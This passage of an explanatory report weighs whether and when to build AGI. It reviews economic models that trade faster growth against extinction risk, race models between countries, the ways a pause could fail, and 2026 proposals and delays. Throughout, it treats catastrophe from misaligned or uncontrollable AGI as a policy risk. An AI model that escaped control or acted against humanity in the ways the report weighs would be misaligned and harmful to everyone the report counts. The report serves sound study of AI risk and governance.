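Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he admits it could greatly change the best date. Several readers also suggested cryonics, the preservation of people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that very few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed up ageing research, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

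## Economic growth weighed against extinction risk

Economists who study AI risk usually weigh it against prosperity, rather than against protection from wars or eruptions. They imagine a planner who wants to maximize expected wellbeing and must decide how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the simplest version. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the yearly chance of extinction is δ. After T years, the planner switches it off and consumption stays at its new level forever. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year at consumption c, and death counts as zero, the planner chooses T to maximise

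e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today. Running the AI slightly longer risks losing u(c) at the rate δ, and adds wellbeing at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which gives

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. If the AI brings 10% growth, switching it on makes sense only if the yearly risk of extinction is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. At a risk of 2%, the planner never switches it on. At 1%, the planner runs it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

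### How quickly extra consumption loses value

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Setting today's consumption to 1 gives u(c) = 6 + ln c. The value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c, and it reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as today (ln c = 4). That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

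Economists use a number, γ, to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. If γ is 2 and c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A year of life is then worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| γ | Utility | Highest possible utility | Best time to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
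|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | No limit | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7 | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Even with logarithmic utility, turning the AI on is barely worth the risk. Its expected utility is 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving it off.

Jones points out that rich and poor people should also disagree. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would start it only if the risk was below about 0.8%.

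### When AI also makes people live longer

In Jones's second model, the planner takes a one-time risk of extinction when deploying the AI, and growth then rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The planner gives each year 2% less weight than the year before, and half of that discount reflects a death rate of 1% a year. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept rather than never deploy the AI.

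| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little utility when γ is 2. It would raise utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7, but ordinary 2% growth would already give people a discounted average of 6.5. The AI therefore adds only half a point out of seven, which would justify a 7.1% risk of extinction. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

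Longer lives would justify far more extinction risk than faster growth would. With γ at 2, halving the death rate without speeding up growth would justify a risk of about 26%, compared with 4.9% for faster growth alone. A fourth television adds little for someone who already has three, but another year of life is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one. This is also why such high risks are acceptable in Bostrom's life-expectancy models.

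If AI brings only growth, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious, because extinction is then a greater loss. If AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future can make the planner accept more risk. In one of Jones's cases, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. The birth rate stays the same in that case, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

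Jones acknowledges that his planner, like Bostrom's simplest model, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Counting extinction as worse than that would lower all these limits. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Ordinary growth and the option of pausing

In Jones's first model, the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post by Tom Houlden, extends the model by adding 2% yearly growth without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner no longer switches the AI on. Running the AI is less worthwhile in this version because it adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would also end the ordinary growth that people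 would otherwise have had.

Houlden then lets the planner pause before deployment while safety improves. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% in some cases and lowers it by about 0.4% in others. For longer pauses, the original results suggested that waiting was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner either discounted the future little or had weakly curved utility. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had selected the best of the nearby options instead of the best overall, and in the corrected results pausing is worthwhile in more cases. The original results are therefore poor evidence that a cautious planner should deploy AI without waiting.

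Gan estimates what customers would lose if a company did its safety research first. In one version of the 18-month scenario described earlier, doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the value they would have gotten from AI services over two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because growing computing power lets the company catch up.

### A planner who almost always refuses

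Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that explosive growth would require AI to take over the important decisions, because waiting for people to decide would slow it down. The planner in their model therefore chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and handing the economy to AI, which might raise growth to 30% a year but might also kill everyone.

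With a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a γ of 2. They also consider an AI that starts out aligned but can't be corrected when its goals turn out to be wrong. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner with a γ of 1.5 would build the AI only if people had at least 196 years before it happened.

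The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. They set utility to zero at the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on one dollar a year. People that far above the minimum would lose a lot of utility by dying and gain almost none from further growth. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value in the same formula raises the limit on acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, which is above Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI. A realistic γ alone therefore does not make the planner refuse almost every risk.

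They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. An economy growing by 30% a year would make up that loss in about seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay in getting rich.

### How much to spend on safety

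*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced about a 0.3% risk of dying from the disease.

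In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. Because most of the inputs are guesses, he repeats the calculation 10 million times with different values. The best level averages 8.1% of GDP a year across these runs. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk is low or money does little to reduce it.

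These figures look too high even by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at today's GDP, and in his model it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person. The model appears to include one year's spending, rather than ten, in its comparison with the lives saved.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides from October 2025, Jones suggests that a smaller budget of about $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify. At $10 million a life, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered the risk to 340 million Americans by about 1 in 34,000.

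### Growing through the danger

In Jones's models, a world without AI has no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption, arguing that if dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation isn't safe, and faster growth may reduce the total risk.

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose also that humanity spends 50 years at a stage where the risk is 0.1% a year and another 50 where it is 0.3%, and then reaches a stage where it is safe. Its chance of surviving to the safe stage is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 90%. Between years 25 and 50, people face three times the yearly risk they would have faced with slower progress, so faster growth looks dangerous at the time even though it makes survival more likely.

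Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes more valuable, which is also why Jones's planner eventually switches the AI off. Yearly risk may therefore rise at first as technology advances, then fall as societies spend more on protection, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Expected growth strengthens the effect, because a richer future gives people more to protect now.

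One reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up growth makes sense if extinction risk is low today but will peak at a very high level. In the simple model, the height of the peak doesn't matter, because humanity has to go through the dangerous period eventually and is safer getting through it quickly. But the reader's doubt is justified if people could use the extra time from slower growth to lower the peak. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could also prefer to delay the dangerous period.

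The argument depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. In it, yearly risk equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now, so protection improves on a fixed schedule. Humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, but no chance if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

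Wealth might not bring safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft, argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In that draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research fall quickly. If the total risk over all future time is infinite, a temporary burst of growth can't prevent extinction.

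The argument for acceleration is weakest for AGI. It is about speeding up all technologies together, and it mainly addresses the danger of staying at a risky level of technology. Much of the danger from AGI is transition risk, which reaching AGI sooner doesn't avoid. The argument applies much better to faster progress in vaccines or clean energy.

### Adding the other existential risks

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) accounts for how income is distributed, which the planners above don't have to consider. It models households that lose income to AI while AI's owners gain. If the households are cautious enough, they would veto AI even when its total benefits exceed its costs, because they can't insure themselves against that loss.

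The omission of risk from pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters is more important to someone who wants AGI as protection. A constant background risk works like a higher discount rate, so including it barely changes the result if AI leaves that risk unchanged. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and no change in ordinary deaths, adding Ord's risk from nuclear war and pathogens raises the highest acceptable AI risk only from 4.88% to 4.91%.

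If AI ends the other risks, the planner should accept more danger from AI. The table uses the same model. The middle column uses Jones's discounting, and the last column gives each year only 0.1% less weight than the year before.

| Yearly extinction risk that AI removes | Highest AI risk worth taking, 2% discounting | Highest AI risk worth taking, 0.1% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.5% |
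| Natural hazards, Ord (0.0001%) | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war and pathogens, superforecasters (0.0012%) | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Nuclear war and pathogens, Ord (0.035%) | 6.6% | 26% |

With Jones's discounting, most of the benefit still comes from growth, and even Ord's figures add less than two percentage points. When the distant future counts almost as much as the present, faster growth is worth very little because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling. The main reason to accept any AI risk is then protection from other dangers. Supervolcanoes and asteroids hardly change the result in either column.

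If AI doubled Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war and pathogens instead of eliminating it, the 4.9% limit would fall to about 3.2%. The limits in the table apply only when the alternative is never building AI. Someone who would accept a 26% risk rather than never build AI should still wait twenty years if waiting would lower the risk to 25%.

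## Whether a pause would make AGI safer in practice

In the timing models, one decision-maker sets the date for AGI and researchers use the wait well. In practice, several companies and governments would each decide for themselves, and a badly run pause could make AGI more dangerous. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

### How a pause could do harm

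If developers stop training larger models, chip makers may still build better chips and researchers may still find more efficient algorithms. People call the resulting unused capacity an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and developers normally move up one doubling at a time. After a five-year pause, they could use 32 times as much in a single step, skipping four intermediate models whose faults they might have learned from. In the extreme case, hardware improves so much that someone could run a dangerous model on a home computer, and no government could control it.

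A pause agreement could prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities after the pause if it limited chip production and made developers scale up gradually. Better algorithms are harder to limit, because a small team can find them without many chips. A very long pause would therefore have to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

A partial pause could also let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose five developers are equally likely to reach AGI first. One would build it with a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other four with a 20% risk, so the average risk is 18%. If the careful one drops out, the risk rises to 20%, unless its example makes the others more careful. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company. It doesn't apply if all the leading developers pause, or if the leader pauses only while it stays ahead.

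*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two reasons why safety researchers may need the systems that a pause would prevent. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones, and strong systems could do some of the safety research themselves. Researchers could still use existing models during a pause on training, so this is mainly an argument against pausing too early and for being ready to stop later.

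In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In their letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they wrote that these tools don't yet exist and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also favour preparing first, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

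Enforcing a pause could lead to war if one country accused another of cheating. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground ones, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre training a new AI looks just like one answering users' questions, so countries would have to let inspectors in. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle, which is probably easier to verify than a speed limit. Racing to build AGI could also lead to war, so only the difference between the two risks counts against a pause.

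Finally, a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom compares this with a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may also prefer to wait a few more decades. A treaty that lapses unless governments renew it would help. The harm from a permanent halt depends on whose lives count. On Toby Ord's estimates, the other listed dangers would take about 300 years to match a 10% risk from AGI, so even a halt that lasted a century too long would do limited damage to humanity's chances of survival. But everyone alive today would lose the chance of a much longer life.

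The table gives the other ten failures on Bostrom's list, with a possible reply to each.

| How a pause, or a call for one, could fail | Reply |
|---|---|
| It comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people unwilling to pause later | Start it when AI reaches a particular ability, not on a fixed date |
| Bad rules create paperwork without reducing risk | Limit the few largest training runs instead of regulating every product |
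| An exemption for national security moves the work to the military | Include governments' own projects |
| Nobody heeds the warnings, no disaster follows, and people stop listening | Give probabilities instead of predicting disaster by a certain date |
| The campaign makes governments see AI as a strategic prize | Many already do |
| The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left | Let businesses go on using existing AI |
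| Existing AI and other dangers threaten people for longer | The timing models already count most of this as background risk |
| Enforcement creates a powerful system of control | Monitor chips and data centres, not citizens |
| Some campaigners turn to violence, and opinion polarises | Campaigners can reject violence, and unchecked development could radicalise people too |
| AI companies unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers | Companies may support limits that also bind their rivals |

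Some of these replies are weaker than others. Monitoring data centres alone works only while training a dangerous model requires one. A pause is also quite likely to cause a recession if investors have paid for data centres expecting much better models.

Recent events are relevant to two of the failures. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The companies therefore didn't unite against the idea, but governments were more hostile. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

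The likely failures also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to add bureaucracy or push the work to the military. A strict international ban would leave developers nowhere to move their work, which also makes it the most likely to become permanent.

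### Why stopping alone buys so little

A company that pauses alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer that expects its rivals to continue may conclude that it would lose its lead by stopping, without making anyone much safer.

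Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this reasoning into a model. Two countries are about to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, and the winner gets its whole value, V. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe of size D. The expected payoffs are

- for the country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
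- for the other country: −(1 − π)D.

Each country prefers to go first if the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. The condition for going first is then V > I/π.

But going first is better than nobody deploying AGI only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, which requires a higher V. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Within it, each country rushes to deploy an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off than if neither had deployed one. The table uses invented numbers, with a cost of 1 and an 80% chance that the AGI is aligned.

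| What has to be true | Lowest V if D is 10 | Lowest V if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A country prefers to go first | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| That country gains, compared with no AGI | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| The two countries together gain, compared with no AGI | 6.25 | 51.25 |

In Tan's model of the AGI race, a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without slowing the race, because holding back protects nobody. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

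A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. If D, the harm from a misaligned AGI, is 100, going first reduces the expected harm by 10. That is more than the deployment cost of 1, so the country would deploy even an AGI that was otherwise worth nothing to it. Both countries may reason this way, although they can't both be the safer one.

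The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if one country's holding back means the other deploys at once. Suppose there is instead a 10% chance that the rival would hold back too, leaving both countries without AGI for now. A country that waits then avoids a tenth of the expected harm. When D is 100, the value at which it prefers to go first rises from 1.25 to 3.75, and at a 50% chance it rises to 13.75.

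Tan makes this assumption to describe a race already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which countries choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't stop the race, because the advantage of winning would remain. But a disaster that frightened both governments could make each more confident that the other would wait.

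Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's. They start with the usual case for racing, in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country is then better off racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

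They think these numbers make racing look too attractive. Racing raises the risk of losing control of AGI, and a rival might start a war to avoid defeat. The winner also might not gain lasting dominance. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

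The argument is persuasive if governments believe the dangers are that large and can check on each other. It is not very reassuring if one of them is sure that the winner takes everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they doubt that any rival is, and they point out that a country's own choices affect what its rival does.

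The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country may pause while the other sprints to catch up. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence of AI accidents with a rival could therefore make a pause safer, though the rival government might suspect that the evidence was a trick to slow it down.

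Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements will work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes making developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. No deposit could match the harm of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still help. Countries could also agree in advance to share the benefits. In the example with D at 10, promising the loser 40% of the value would raise the threshold for going first from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which the two countries together gain. But a winner with AGI might be powerful enough to break the promise.

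Inspections would calm the race while both countries were far from AGI. Once AGI was close, they could make the race worse, because a country that learned its rival was about to win might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share AGI's benefits.

Governments can also prepare for a race without trying to win or slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This strategy needs no agreement with China and could make war less likely, but it would do less to stop a developer from losing control of its own AGI.

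### Will someone build AGI anyway?

Bostrom began his 2003 argument with the premise that someone will probably build superintelligence eventually. This is hard to deny over several centuries, which is a good reason not to treat "never" as the only alternative to building AGI now. But dismissing a pause requires the much stronger claim that someone will build AGI within a few years whatever anyone else decides.

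In the race models, each side may keep going if it expects the other to. Believing that AGI is inevitable can therefore help make it so, but the models don't establish that it is inevitable. The decision also lies with few people. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and the US and Chinese governments could restrain most of the others. Such a small group could in principle agree to pause, but each member has a lot to gain from refusing.

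If AGI is inevitable soon, the risks from supervolcanoes and nuclear war are at most a reason to build it slightly sooner, because it will be available to deal with them anyway. Someone who defends a company's work on AGI by saying that others would do it regardless also has to show that the company's involvement makes the result safer.

### Proposals and delays in 2026

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the delay as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and estimates that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, while companies in several countries developed AI gradually and in the open. According to Axios' *First look*, the extra decade is meant to give researchers time to learn how to control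 AI, and governments time to deal with job losses and keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

The plan wouldn't stop economic growth. In a footnote quoted by one reader of the announcement, the average person's wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. Semafor's *View* likewise argues that existing AI could support years of growth, but compares the plan's cooperation between world leaders to a fairy tale. The same reader also raises the possibility that governments would simply take over the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if nobody is likely to listen.

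On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic intends to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

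Amodei calls six weeks substantial, given how close together the companies are. But Anthropic's rivals are not waiting, so the delay will probably postpone AGI by less than six weeks. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to give governments more time. It also means that the delay does little harm, while any safety work Anthropic does in those six weeks keeps its full value. Reassigning staff to safety work may therefore matter more than the delay itself.

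Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one, and that it decides for itself when the work is good enough. The company had already disclosed in its October share prospectus that there would be a delay of more than a month. Because misleading investors would carry legal risk, the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real.

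Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants all AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much less than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

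Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a longer slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about whether developers can make AI safe without stopping.

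Amodei supports capability thresholds. WPXI reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. A pause under such a rule would have no fixed length, since it would last until the safeguards matched the AI's abilities. Bostrom thinks rules of this kind might be better in theory than an outright ban, but warns that precise criteria are hard to write. If the threshold is badly chosen, a company could stay below it while making its AI more dangerous in other ways.

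The table compares these delays, using Ord's figure of about 0.035% a year for the risk from nuclear war and pathogens, and today's 170,000 deaths a day. The comparison assumes that a successful AGI would immediately end both the risk and the deaths. The last two columns show how much each delay would have to reduce a 10% risk from AGI to be worthwhile, first for humanity's survival and then for the lifespans of people alive today, without discounting.

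| Measure | Delay | Background risk | Deaths during the delay | Needed for humanity's survival | Needed for people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay, if it postponed AGI by the full six weeks | 42 days | 0.004% | 7 million | below 9.996% | below 9.92% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.004% | 6 million | below 9.997% | below 9.93% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.012% | 21 million | below 9.99% | below 9.8% |
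| Capability thresholds, for each year of delay they cause | 1 year | 0.035% | 62 million | below 9.97% | below 9.3% |
| Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | 10 years | 0.35% | 620 million | below 9.7% | below 2.6% |

The ten-year plan easily passes the test for humanity's survival if safety work makes steady progress. If that work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in earlier examples, a 10% risk would fall to 3.7% over the decade. That is just above the 2.6% needed to pass the test for people alive today. But if the risk starts at 50%, it only has to fall below 46%, and the same rate of progress would bring it to about 18%.
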